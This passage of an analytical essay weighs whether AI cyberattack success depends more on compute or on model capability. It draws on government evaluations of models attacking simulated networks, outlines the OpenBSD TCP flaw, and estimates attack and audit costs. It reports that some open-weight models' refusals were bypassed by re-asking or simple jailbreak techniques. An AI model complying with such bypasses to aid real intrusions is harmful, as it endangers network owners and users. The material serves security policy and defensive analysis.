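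The results also give antirez some support, because weaker models gained less from a large token budget. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* points out that older models such as GPT-4o flatten out early in AISI's chart. But AISI gave GPT-4o only 10 million tokens per attempt, so nobody knows how it would have done with 100 million. A newer open-weight model is better evidence, because it had the full 100 million tokens and kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled.

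Ten attempts per model is a small sample. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate from 7% to 65% (own arithmetic, 95% interval), so the increase from three to six could be partly luck. The averages over 32 steps are more informative because even failed attempts contribute to them.

The simulated network is also easier to attack than a real one. According to CAISI, it has no defenders or defensive tools, and nothing happens to a model that sets off alerts. The attacker starts with access to the network. AISI therefore says it can't tell whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems.

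Another difference probably matters more to the dispute over finding flaws. The designers put a path through the network on purpose, so a model that keeps trying is looking for something that exists. A defender auditing a program doesn't know whether it has another flaw to find, or when to stop searching.

### Larger budgets on smaller tasks

AISI has tested the effect of budgets more systematically on shorter exercises, in which a model must find and exploit a weakness in a single target. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, the institute and Irregular, a security company, each gave older and newer models far larger budgets than testers normally allow. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million tokens to AISI's limit of 50 million.

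The success rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points. In AISI's example, a model might solve 5% of tasks with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. On the same curve, reaching 55% would take another 25-fold increase, to 1.25 billion tokens (own arithmetic). Böhme and Falk found the same kind of curve for fuzzing.

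Older models gained less from the larger budgets. In the July briefing, AISI measured this with time horizons, the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes with 80% success. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the best models' horizon from about 2 hours to about 14. Because newer models gain more, the frontier appears to advance about 60% faster when AISI measures it with the larger budget.

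The briefing suggests that the minimum budgets depend on how long a task would take a skilled person. Across 78 cyber tasks and 211 software tasks, the fewest tokens any model used to solve a task rose from thousands for a minute of human work to millions for an hour and billions for a week. If that holds for finding flaws, a subtle one may need a long investigation that ten short runs can't replace.

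More tokens don't help on every task. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, every model AISI tested stopped improving within its usual token budget. AISI thinks compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code or testing an exploit. That supports Breunig's view of software flaws, since an agent can check whether a program crashes.

Continuing a run past a certain point wastes money. Irregular proposes measuring the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. This cost falls at first as the budget grows. It then rises because the extra tokens go to runs in which the model has already made a fatal mistake or met a problem it can't solve.

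### The OpenBSD bug

Antirez's example is a 27-year-old flaw that Mythos Preview found in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw lets an attacker crash any OpenBSD machine that answers over TCP, the protocol that carries much of the internet's traffic. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) explain how it works in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*.

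A computer receiving data can report which stretches have arrived, and OpenBSD keeps a list of the gaps. The code checks the end of each reported stretch but not its start, which is usually harmless. Separately, if one report closes the only gap and also makes the code add a new one, the code writes to an invalid memory address and the machine crashes. For both to happen, the code must find that the stretch starts before the gap and also after the last byte received. No position is really both, but OpenBSD compares positions by subtraction, and the result has the wrong sign when they are about two billion apart. Since the code doesn't check the start, an attacker can choose one that far away and satisfy both conditions.

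A model has to combine all three facts to see the danger. According to antirez, weak models notice the missing check or the subtraction problem and report a bug without understanding why the combination matters. Somewhat better models make fewer such false claims, so they report nothing. He says he tested this, and suggests readers try it with GPT-OSS-120b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI.

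Others ran similar tests and got mixed results. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, written for the security company AISLE, Fort gave eight small or cheap models only the relevant code and queried each one once. GPT-OSS-120b explained the whole chain, which directly contradicts antirez, but none of the other seven models did. Fort graded written explanations, and nobody ran an exploit.

In *Needles and haystacks* (2026), Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools, ran five other models eight times each. None of them identified the complete flaw when given the whole file. When given only the function that contains it, Opus 4.6 named all three ingredients of the flaw in one run and two in the other seven. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* reports that the security company Vidoc got better results with Opus 4.6, which reproduced the flaw in all three runs, while GPT-5.4 missed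 it every time.

The claim that weaker models never find the flaw is too strong. Whether they find it depends heavily on how much of the search someone has already done for them. All of these testers knew where the flaw was. A defender who doesn't would have to show the model every function in turn and sort through its reports, which could be a lot of work. When Fort gave six models FreeBSD code in which a different flaw had been repaired, three of them reported a vulnerability in all three runs.

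Mythos Preview's thousand runs on OpenBSD also differed from the repeated runs antirez describes. Carlini and colleagues told each agent to focus on a different file, to avoid finding the same bug hundreds of times. The whole search cost under $20,000, and the successful run cost under $50. Most of the money therefore went to covering more code, which is useful even if a second look at the same file would add nothing.

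### Running the same search again

Several experiments have measured what repeated runs add. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026) ran models five times on the same JavaScript code with the same instructions. Claude reported 158 findings that Snyk's conventional scanner had also reported, and 134 of them appeared in all five runs. It reported another 161 that the scanner hadn't, and 80 of those appeared in only one run.

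A second run therefore mostly repeats the well-supported findings and adds new ones that may be either real flaws the scanner missed or errors by the model. Counting the new findings as discoveries would overstate the benefit of repeated runs.

Repetition helped in *The History Is the Detector* (2026), a study of the widely used image library Pillow. Ten runs of the small model GPT-5 mini covered 97 to 99% of what stronger models found. But the models were checking a prepared list of candidates, so they didn't have to work out where to look, which is the hard part of the search.

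Stronger models also repeat themselves. Carlini and colleagues asked models to turn known Firefox flaws into working exploits. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. According to flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, a blog post hostile to Anthropic that cites the company's documentation, nearly all the successful runs relied on the same two flaws. Without those two, the rate of full success fell from 72.4% to 4.4%. Mythos Preview was still far better than Opus 4.6 at exploiting those two flaws.

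### What does an attempt cost?

Breunig put the cost of one attempt on AISI's network at $12,500. This figure matters for his argument because it suggests that only well-funded attackers can compete, but it seems far too high.

Crosley (2026), in *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work*, traced Breunig's figure to the price of Mythos Preview's output. Anthropic charged $125 per million tokens the model wrote and $25 per million it read, and Breunig's figure is the cost of 100 million tokens if the model wrote all of them. In July, AISI published prices for runs of the same length in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. A run cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, whose list prices are a fifth of Mythos Preview's.

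| How to price 100 million tokens | Cost |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, all tokens at the output price | $12,500 |
| Mythos Preview, all tokens at the input price | $2,500 |
| Mythos Preview, at five times the Opus 4.6 run | about $425 |
| Opus 4.6, as AISI priced it | about $85 |

I calculated the second and third rows myself, and the third assumes that Mythos Preview reads and writes in the same proportions as Opus 4.6.

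An agent reads far more tokens than it writes. At each step it reads the record of everything it has done so far, then writes a short command. If the record is 100,000 tokens long and the command is 500, the agent reads 200 tokens for each one it writes.

That can't be the whole explanation, since 100 million tokens at Opus 4.6's input price of $5 per million would still cost $500. Caching is probably the reason for the rest. Providers charge much less for text that the model has just read, and most of the record is the same from one step to the next. The billing in *The History Is the Detector* fits this. One model used 479 million tokens for $71, but at list prices they would have cost about $96 even if all of them had been input (own arithmetic). AISI doesn't explain its prices, so caching is an inference.

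Nobody has published the price of a run that finished the attack. If each attempt costs about $425 and three in ten succeed, a success would cost roughly $1,400. Breunig's figure implies about $42,000 per success (own arithmetic for both). Anthropic has since cut prices for models of this class by more than half.

As Crosley notes, lower prices help both sides, so they don't refute Breunig's rule, which is about who spends more. But they let many more people attack. A defender who expected a few rich attackers may face many poor ones, each able to afford several attempts.

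### How extra runs and better models combine

*Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (2026) comes closest to the test that would separate the two views. Seven models each searched 12 targets in the Windows kernel, and the researchers counted the distinct bugs found as the budget for each search grew to 3 million output tokens.

The strongest model, Sol, found 51 bugs with its first million tokens per search, at a cost of $1,500. Only one other model, Opus, passed that number with three times as many tokens, and it found just five more bugs for 6.7 times the cost. The last million tokens are the most telling:

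| Model | New bugs from the last million tokens per search |
|---|---|
| Sol | 43 |
| Opus | 14 |
| Kimi | 8 |
| GLM | 5 |
| Luna | 0 |

Luna had run out of bugs it could find, which is what antirez would predict. Sol was still finding nearly as many as at the start, which fits Breunig's view. The amount of code each model read didn't explain the difference. Across all 84 searches, the number of functions a model inspected had almost no correlation with the number of bugs it found (−0.04).

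A weak model can still be good value. DeepSeek found only 19 bugs, but they cost $11 each, the lowest cost per bug of any model. The results don't show whether DeepSeek would catch up if as much were spent on it as on Sol, which cost $4,300 in total, because the budgets were equal in tokens rather than dollars.

Between strong models, more time can make up for lower capability. XBOW, which sells automated attack testing, found Mythos Preview the most precise model per token. But GPT-5.5 often produced equal or better results for less money when given more time, The Decoder reports. The exception was the part of Chrome that isolates the browser's JavaScript engine, where Mythos Preview found real vulnerabilities and earlier models had produced only false positives.

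More runs therefore help only when the model is capable enough to find a given flaw. Newer models are capable of finding more flaws, which is probably why they gain the most from extra tokens.

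## How little does an attacker need?

The claim that attacks need only a fixed capability depends on how good a model an attacker needs and how soon someone OpenAI or Anthropic would turn away can get one. Such a person will probably use an open-weight model, since nobody can block their access to it.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

In July 2026 AISI compared two leading open-weight models with closed ones on 70 narrow tasks, such as exploiting a web application or breaking a cipher. Eighteen of the tasks suit a technical person with little security experience, and eight normally require ten or more years of it. Each model had five attempts at each task and 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. Through most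 of 2025, AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months between open and closed models.

GLM-5.2 kept up with those older models at every level of difficulty, though eight expert tasks are too few to tell us much about its performance on the hardest work. AISI also warns that the result can't be used to predict whether open-weight models will repeat the unusually large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 to be significantly less capable than the strongest closed US models.

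The gap was wider on "The Last Ones", AISI's simulated company network. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which wasn't a leading model for cyberattacks even when it came out. AISI gives this comparison less weight because it has only a few simulated networks. AISI also can't tell whether a model that stalls lacks the hacking skill for the next step or has trouble sustaining a long plan.

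Later estimates are similar. Barry's figure of 6 to 7 months is for GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August and which was the best open-weight model by November. Epoch AI puts the average lag in general ability since January 2026 at four months, so open-weight models seem to be further behind in cyber skills than they are overall.

The lag in months between closed and open-weight models helps to predict when an attack becomes possible for people without access to closed models. Suppose that breaking into a network takes a level of skill that the best closed model first reached in September. If the lag is six months, an attacker with an open-weight model can break in from about March. An easier network may have been within reach for a year already, and a harder one may be safe until about six months after a closed model reaches the skill it requires.

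### What can someone with modest hardware do?

These estimates are for the best open-weight models, some of which are very large. Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to TechInformed. Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, it would fill the memory of about 44 graphics cards with 32 gigabytes each (own arithmetic). Someone with one ordinary computer has to use a much smaller model, so they are probably more than 4 to 7 months behind the frontier, though AISI's comparison doesn't show how much more.

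Slow hardware is less of an obstacle if it can hold the model. At 100 tokens per second, an attempt of 100 million tokens would take nearly twelve days (own arithmetic), or less if the machine can reuse its work on text it has already read. An attacker who isn't in a hurry might accept that.

Attackers don't need to own the hardware, though, because they can pay a company that runs the model. AISI calculated what its tests would cost at the developers' advertised prices:

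| Model | 100 million tokens on the simulated network | Average cost of a task that both models in the pair always solve |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | about $85 | $15.17 |
| GLM-5.2 | about $46 | $6.12 |
| Opus 4.5 | about $85 | $12.50 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | $1.19 | $0.28 |

AISI ran the open-weight models through other providers, so the real costs may differ. At these prices, $1,000 would buy 21 attempts with GLM-5.2 or 840 with DeepSeek V4-Pro (own arithmetic). But DeepSeek V4-Pro got stuck earlier in the network, and hundreds of attempts may all get stuck in the same place. On tasks it can do reliably, it is about 45 times cheaper than the closed model it matches.

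A November test by the Israeli company A Security also found that a DeepSeek model was much cheaper than closed ones. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that seven models attacked web applications built for the test, each with 14 planted flaws. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws per run, more than any other model, at $0.81 per confirmed flaw, compared with $9.54 to $31.85 for the closed models. GLM-5.3 cost $10.49 per flaw but was the only model to find every flaw at least once in three runs. All the models started from a list of 100 leads, and the prices exclude the work of producing such a list, so a full attack would cost more.

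The safeguards on some models do little to hinder attackers. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused requests from AISI's testers, but they got past the refusals by asking again. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques defeated GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time and never defeated Claude's. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but the government testers similarly found that Kimi K3 attempted every attack they asked for despite its safeguards.

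### Kimi K3

Evidence so far suggests that an attacker needs very little, but it comes from comparisons with closed models that were several months old. In July, AISI and CAISI compared K3 with the strongest closed models of the time and found a large gap.

ExploitBench, a test developed at Carnegie Mellon University, contains 41 real flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. The model receives a description of each flaw and tries to build an exploit. It gets credit for each of 16 capabilities it reaches, the last of which is arbitrary code execution, or running any program the attacker likes. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports scores of 32.2% for K3, 24.4% for GLM-5.2 and 76.2% for the leading US models. K3 didn't achieve code execution on any of the 41 tasks, while the leading US models achieved it on an average of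 20.

The percentages make K3 look closer to the leaders than an attacker would find it. On average it reached about 5 of the 16 capabilities, more than 40% of the roughly 12 that the US models reached (own arithmetic). But an attacker who wants to take over a computer needs the last capability, which K3 never reached. A partial exploit has some use in research, and perhaps for crashing a program.

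K3 did better on the simulated network. It reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable US models. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. CAISI concluded that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone directs it to and gives it initial access.

One success in ten attempts is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 0.3% to 45% (own arithmetic, 95% interval). If the true rate is 10%, an attacker who makes 22 attempts has a 90% chance of at least one success. Those attempts would cost about $1,000 at GLM-5.2's price, and probably more with K3. So an unreliable model may be enough for a patient attacker, provided that failed attempts have no other consequences. That holds on the simulated network, which nobody is watching, but on a real network any failed attempt could alert the owner.

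The gap may also be smaller in practice than in the test. AISI and CAISI switched off the US models' safeguards to measure their maximum capability, but the public versions refuse many of these requests. For someone using the public versions, the useful comparison is between K3 and a closed model with its safeguards on. Nobody has published that comparison for ExploitBench.

The Decoder suggests that distillation, or training on another model's output, might explain why K3 is weaker at cyberattacks than at most other tasks. Michael Kratsios, a US science advisor, has accused Moonshot of distilling K3 from an Anthropic model. Anthropic's safeguards block advanced requests for help with cyberattacks, so that model's output would contain few examples of the relevant skills. If this is right, the refusals of closed models also slow the spread of dangerous skills to open-weight models, which would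 help explain why open-weight models lag further behind in cyber than in general ability. But the accusation is unproven, and even if it is true, distillation may not be the reason for K3's weakness in cyber.

### Three months later

Any such barrier didn't last long. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) says that when Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in August, the company reported that only two of the models it had tested, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, scored higher on ExploitBench. Developers' own test results deserve some suspicion, but in October researchers at Epoch AI tested the model on a real browser.

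Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, describe how GLM-5.3 attacked recent releases of Firefox, which has about 200 million users. Firefox's developers publish security fixes in its public code before the fixed version reaches users, and the researchers gave the model access to these fixes. Working without human help in an isolated environment, the model built web pages that could read the files on any visitor's computer. It succeeded against all six releases the researchers tried, using about $1,000 of compute for each. The attacks took 12 to 48 hours to develop, according to a Russian news report, *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026).

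These six successes can't be compared with K3's zero in 41 to measure three months' progress, because ExploitBench uses a different browser and the two tests give the model different help and require different results. But despite K3's failure, open-weight models could attack a modern browser by October.

Each of the six successful attacks needed a further, unpublished flaw, and GLM-5.3 found the same one every time. When Mozilla, which makes Firefox, repaired that flaw in the release of 27 October, all six attacks stopped working. Given this discovery overlap, Mozilla would probably have found the flaw too, for about $1,000, if it had run the same search earlier.

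The researchers then spent about $100,000 trying to do the same to Chrome and failed. One successful attack on Firefox cost about a hundredth of that, so Chrome seems to have required more skill than the model had, and extra spending didn't make up for it. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) caution in *The Epoch Brief* that better prompts or a stronger model could change the result.

### How defenders raise the threshold

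Firefox and Chrome faced the same model, so the skill an attacker needs depends on the target. A defender can raise the skill needed by removing flaws that weaker models can find.

Few codebases have been audited as often as curl, a code library that programs use to transfer data. Its maintainers had reportedly used several AI scanners before they got access to Mythos Preview. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw in curl and reported four others that turned out to be false. Curl's lead maintainer concluded that the new model was no better at finding flaws than the earlier tools. Epoch AI thinks the earlier tools were already very good. In either case, an attacker who used an ordinary model on curl would now find very little.

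Defenders can also make an attack harder by changing when they publish repairs they would make anyway. An attack on Firefox may need one flaw to take over the part of the browser that displays a page and another to escape from it. Thomas reports in *Firefox : pourquoi Mozilla veut éviter de publier certains correctifs en même temps* that Mozilla plans to stagger some repairs so that the published code less often contains clues to both flaws at once. An attacker who works out one flaw from that code would then have to find the other with less help, which takes a better model or a longer search.

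AISI tested a much more thorough attempt to raise the threshold, a simulated company network called Zero Energy. It spent five months building the network with help from the security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed it. Unlike "The Last Ones", the network had strong security controls and no deliberate path for the attacker to find. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had not expected any model released in 2026 to break in.

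The extra security worked against GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed every attempt on Zero Energy. That model had the best result on "The Last Ones" in July, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. In December, however, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two newer models had succeeded in every run they completed. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve of its attempts. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) puts its median cost at $168 and its median time at 15.4 hours. The medians for the older GPT-6 Astra were $429 and 42.6 hours.

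| Target | Model | Result | Compute cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The Last Ones" (weak security) | GLM-5.2 (open) | step 11 of 32 on average | about $46 per attempt |
| "The Last Ones" | Kimi K3 (open) | finished 1 of 10 attempts | not published |
| Zero Energy (strong security) | GPT-5.6 Sol (closed) | failed every attempt | not published |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra (closed) | succeeded in all 12 attempts | $168 at the median |
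| Six Firefox releases | GLM-5.3 (open) | succeeded against all six | about $1,000 each |
| Chrome | GLM-5.3 (open) | failed | about $100,000 in total |

In this table, success has little to do with spending. The most expensive effort failed, and an attack on the hardened network cost less than four runs of GLM-5.2 on the weak one. This is good evidence for the part of the threshold claim that says a sufficiently skilled model can succeed cheaply, but poor evidence that the threshold stays fixed. Zero Energy's controls stopped a model that had led the field in July, but two newer models had got past them by December.

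AISI attached several warnings to the Zero Energy result. The testers had switched off the models' safeguards, along with some Windows protections that didn't work well on the simulated machines. A misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The network had automated protection on its computers but no security staff to notice and respond to an intruder. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, therefore says the result doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organization, or that it could evade a capable security team.

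According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, he also points out that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. Using AISI's estimate that open-weight models lag by 4 to 6 months, he expects them to reach a similar level during 2027. An organization that matched Zero Energy's security in 2026 and then stopped improving would therefore gain perhaps a year of protection from attackers with open-weight models, and one with weaker security would gain less.

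### Any victim or a particular one

How much skill an attacker needs also depends on whether they care who the victim is. A criminal who wants ransom money can attack whichever company has the worst security, but a spy who wants one ministry's files has to get past that ministry's defenses, however good they are. Haigh thinks it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some share of UK company networks on their own, which would be enough for the criminal.

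Suppose an attacker's model can break into 2% of 10,000 organizations, but the attacker can't tell in advance which ones. Each attempt costs $50 in compute.

| Attacker's spending | Attempts | Expected victims if any will do | Chance of getting one particular victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | 1 | 0.02 | 2% |
| $5,000 | 100 | 2 | 2% |
| $500,000 | 10,000 | 200 | 2% |

An attacker who will accept any victim gains in proportion to their spending, which contradicts the claim that attackers have little use for more compute. These gains stop only once the attacker has tried all 10,000 organizations. After that, they need a better model or have to wait until the organizations develop new weaknesses. An attacker who wants a particular organization succeeds for $50 if it is among the vulnerable 2%, and otherwise fails however much they spend.

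The particular-victim column assumes that a model either can or can't break into a given organization. If it succeeds only some of the time, as K3 did on "The Last Ones", repeated attempts improve the odds against a particular victim too. But each failure gives that victim another chance to notice the attack, while an attacker who will accept any victim can move on to another.

The phrase "fixed capability" covers two quite different attackers. The spy doesn't need much compute, which fits the claim, but needs high capability if the target is well defended, and even more capability when the target improves its security. The criminal needs much less skill, perhaps that of an open-weight model from last year, but can use nearly as much compute as they can afford.

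Many attacks don't need the skills that ExploitBench measures. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* reports NCSC figures showing that 88% of incidents at large organizations began with flaws in systems open to the public, deceptive messages, the misuse of real accounts, or weaknesses in remote access. An attacker who has tricked an employee into giving up a password may not need any software flaw. Models probably became good enough to write convincing messages some time ago, so more compute mostly lets attackers reach more people. In its annual review, *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC says that AI is unlikely to change what attackers fundamentally want but highly likely to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of their work.

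Even so, more compute doesn't always mean more victims. In attacks on widely used software, the model does most of its work once. An exploit for a Firefox release could work on anyone still using that release, so the $1,000 is a fixed cost, however many people the attacker targets. The attacker then has to get people to visit the page without being detected. Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* makes a similar point about known vulnerabilities in general. Building the exploit used to be the step that depended most on scarce experts, but Mythos Preview did it without human help for 8 of 18 Firefox patches and 8 of 21 Windows patches. Finding targets, delivering the exploit and avoiding detection still take time and resources.

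No two company networks are alike, so an agent that has broken into one has to explore the next almost from the beginning, using roughly as many tokens. The number of victims therefore depends on the attacker's compute, and a criminal group with a hundred times the budget could attack roughly a hundred times as many companies, as long as enough of them are vulnerable.

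## Can defenders audit and repair all the software that matters?

The number of victims an attacker can reach depends partly on how many flaws remain in the software those victims use. To use a lead in compute to protect a whole country, defenders would have to search all the important software, repair the flaws they find and install the repairs on every machine. Searching uses the most compute of these steps, and it isn't very expensive at current prices.

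### What would it cost to search a billion lines of code?

Nobody has an agreed list of the software that matters, but a billion lines is a plausible amount. Firefox has more than 30 million lines, according to Mozilla, and a billion lines is about 25 times the size of the Linux kernel. At ten tokens per line, which is still a guess, that comes to 10 billion tokens. Opus 4.6 costs $5 per million tokens of input, so having it read everything once would cost $50,000. (This and the other estimates for a billion lines are own arithmetic.)

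One reading isn't an audit. An agent looking for flaws rereads code, compares distant parts of a program and runs tests. Suppose this takes a thousand times as many tokens as a single reading, or 10 trillion tokens. The earlier prices for runs of 100 million tokens then give these totals:

| Model | 100 million tokens | Audit of a billion lines |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, at April prices | about $425 | about $43 million |
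| Opus 4.6 | about $85 | about $8.5 million |
| GLM-5.2 | about $46 | about $4.6 million |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | $1.19 | about $120,000 |

Anthropic's later price cuts would bring the first row below about $21 million.

The factor of a thousand is the weakest part of this estimate, but the costs of two real searches are in the same range. In August 2025 DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge, in which seven teams' systems looked for flaws without human help. They analyzed 54 million lines for $359,000, according to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*. At that rate, a billion lines would cost about $6.6 million. OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel cost $1.2 million, or 3 cents per line, which would be $30 million for a billion lines. But the agents concentrated on 7% of the kernel. Searching a billion lines that closely would cost about $430 million.

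A large government or technology company could afford even the highest of these figures. In the invented example of a country with a million programs, the defender could afford to check everything if a thorough check cost $1,000 per program, but not if it cost $100,000. At 3 to 43 cents per line, checking a 100,000-line program would cost between $3,000 and $43,000, so the real price seems to be between those two prices.

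Defenders would also have to repeat the audit, because developers keep changing the code. Searching only the changes is much cheaper and may work better. In the AI Cyber Challenge, the teams found 22 planted flaws that an ordinary fuzzer missed, and in 15 of those cases the organizers had directed the systems to a recent change. Mozilla plans to scan changes to Firefox as developers make them. But whenever a better model appears, the old code needs another search. If that happens twice a year, a $30 million audit would cost $60 million a year.

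### What have audits found?

The organizers of the AI Cyber Challenge planted 63 flaws in copies of real open-source programs. Each team had $85,000 of cloud computing, $50,000 of credit for language models and about 143 hours. Together the teams' systems found 54 of the flaws and patched 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). DARPA says they also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted. Zhang, Park and colleagues count 25 in *SoK* (2026), a later analysis of the competition's records.

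DARPA's figure of about $152 per task understates what the results cost. A completed task could be a demonstration that a flaw existed, a patch, a verdict on someone else's bug report, or a submission linking these together, and several teams often completed the same task. Total spending was about $8,300 for each of the 43 planted flaws that the systems patched (own arithmetic).

Five of the seven teams spent less than a quarter of their model credit. The winner, Team Atlanta, spent the most, but Zhang and colleagues attribute its lead mainly to reliability. The second- and third-place systems stopped working partway through, and another produced more than 1,200 demonstrations of a single flaw before it crashed. An ordinary fuzzer running for up to six hours found 34 of the 63 planted flaws, and a system that reliably applied such basic techniques would have ranked in the top three. So, at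 least in 2025, defenders were limited by unreliable software rather than by compute.

Mozilla's work on Firefox is a better guide to what newer models can do. In early 2026, Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them high severity, which is almost a fifth of the high-severity flaws it fixed in all of 2025 (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026, *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox’s security*). Mythos Preview then found another 271, which Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150 (Mozilla, *The zero-days are numbered*).

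Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes running many copies of the model in parallel, each told to look for bugs in a particular file. A copy that suspected a bug had to write and run a test that triggered it. Mozilla had tried older models, such as GPT-4, without this step, and they raised too many false alarms to be useful. The method turns inference compute into confirmed flaws fairly directly, and Mozilla says it can easily switch to better models.

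OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel worked in a similar way. The model reproduced 1,724 of the possible bugs and built working exploits for 948, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026). The cost was about $700 per reproduced bug and $1,300 per exploit (own arithmetic).

### Do repeat audits find fewer flaws?

If defenders were close to saturation, a second search of the same code with the same model and budget should find much less than the first. Nobody seems to have published such a test for a large program in real use. The search of Windows kernel code described earlier comes closest. In that search, a weak model stopped finding new bugs, but the strongest one didn't.

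Firefox has been through several rounds with different models:

| Round | Model | Security flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox 148 | Opus 4.6 | 22 |
| Firefox 150 (April) | Mythos Preview | 271 |
| Firefox 159 (October) | OpenAI's tools | 167 |
| OpenAI's announcement in November | GPT-6 Cyber | 81 |

The October figure is from TecStudio's *Firefox 159 corrige 167 falhas de segurança descobertas com IA da OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI's 81 flaws may be among those 167, so adding the two figures could count the same flaws twice.

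Mozilla had also improved its search methods, so the jump from 22 to 271 isn't purely the effect of a better model. Some of the 167 flaws in the October figure were probably in code that Mythos Preview had already searched, which would mean the April audit was far from complete. But without knowing how much each search cost and which flaws were in new code, nobody can tell whether the returns are falling. Counting Mozilla's public announcements doesn't help either, because Mozilla used to group many internally found bugs under one public identifier, called a CVE, and now gives each its own (Braun and Kerschbaumer, 2026, *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*).

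Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, told Wired that automated tools can now cover, as far as Mozilla can tell, every kind of bug that leads to vulnerabilities, Jacobs reports in *Mozilla uses Anthropic's Mythos to uncover 271 bugs in Firefox 150*. He argues that attackers used to benefit from flaws that people could find and machines couldn't, because an attacker could pay an expert to spend months looking for one. If machines can find all of these flaws cheaply, he says, defenders can find them first.

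But defenders who can find every kind of flaw may not have found every flaw. When Epoch AI tested GLM-5.3 on Firefox in October, Mozilla had been searching for flaws with stronger models for eight months. It had still either missed or not yet repaired the unpublished flaw that all six attacks used.

The heavily audited curl, which has about 240,000 lines and is much smaller than Firefox, may be closer to the point where more searching finds mostly false reports and minor flaws. In November its lead maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, said he had received 45 more reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 he had analyzed, 19 weren't vulnerabilities and he had confirmed six as low severity, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026).

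Defenders could estimate how many flaws a program has from how often independent searches find the same ones, much as ecologists estimate animal populations. If two searches each find 100 flaws and 50 of those are the same, the program has about 100 × 100 / 50 = 200 flaws, of which the searches have missed about 50. The estimate is too low if some flaws are easier to find than others, since both searches will find the easy ones.

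There is some evidence that AI searches overlap. Anthropic's public list of findings in open-source software has 7,349 entries, and Anthropic has marked 1,654 of them, or 23%, as duplicates of its other findings. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that the maintainers of OpenSSH, a widely used program for logging in to remote computers, have seen several cases where an AI tool found a security bug and another researcher later found it independently. Neither source gives a rate for the formula, because nobody has published how the searches divided up the code. But the overlap is large enough that defenders can't assume nobody else will find a flaw before it is repaired.

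### What happens to a flaw after a model finds it?

In April Anthropic started Project Glasswing, in which companies including Apple, Amazon, Cisco and Microsoft use Mythos Preview to search for flaws in their software. Anthropic also searches open-source software itself and publishes how many of its findings have reached each stage of the process. These are the counts for 2 November from Anthropic (2026):

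| Stage | Findings | What it mostly takes |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws that Claude found | 37,966 | compute |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 | experts' time |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 | experts' time |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 | experts' and maintainers' time |
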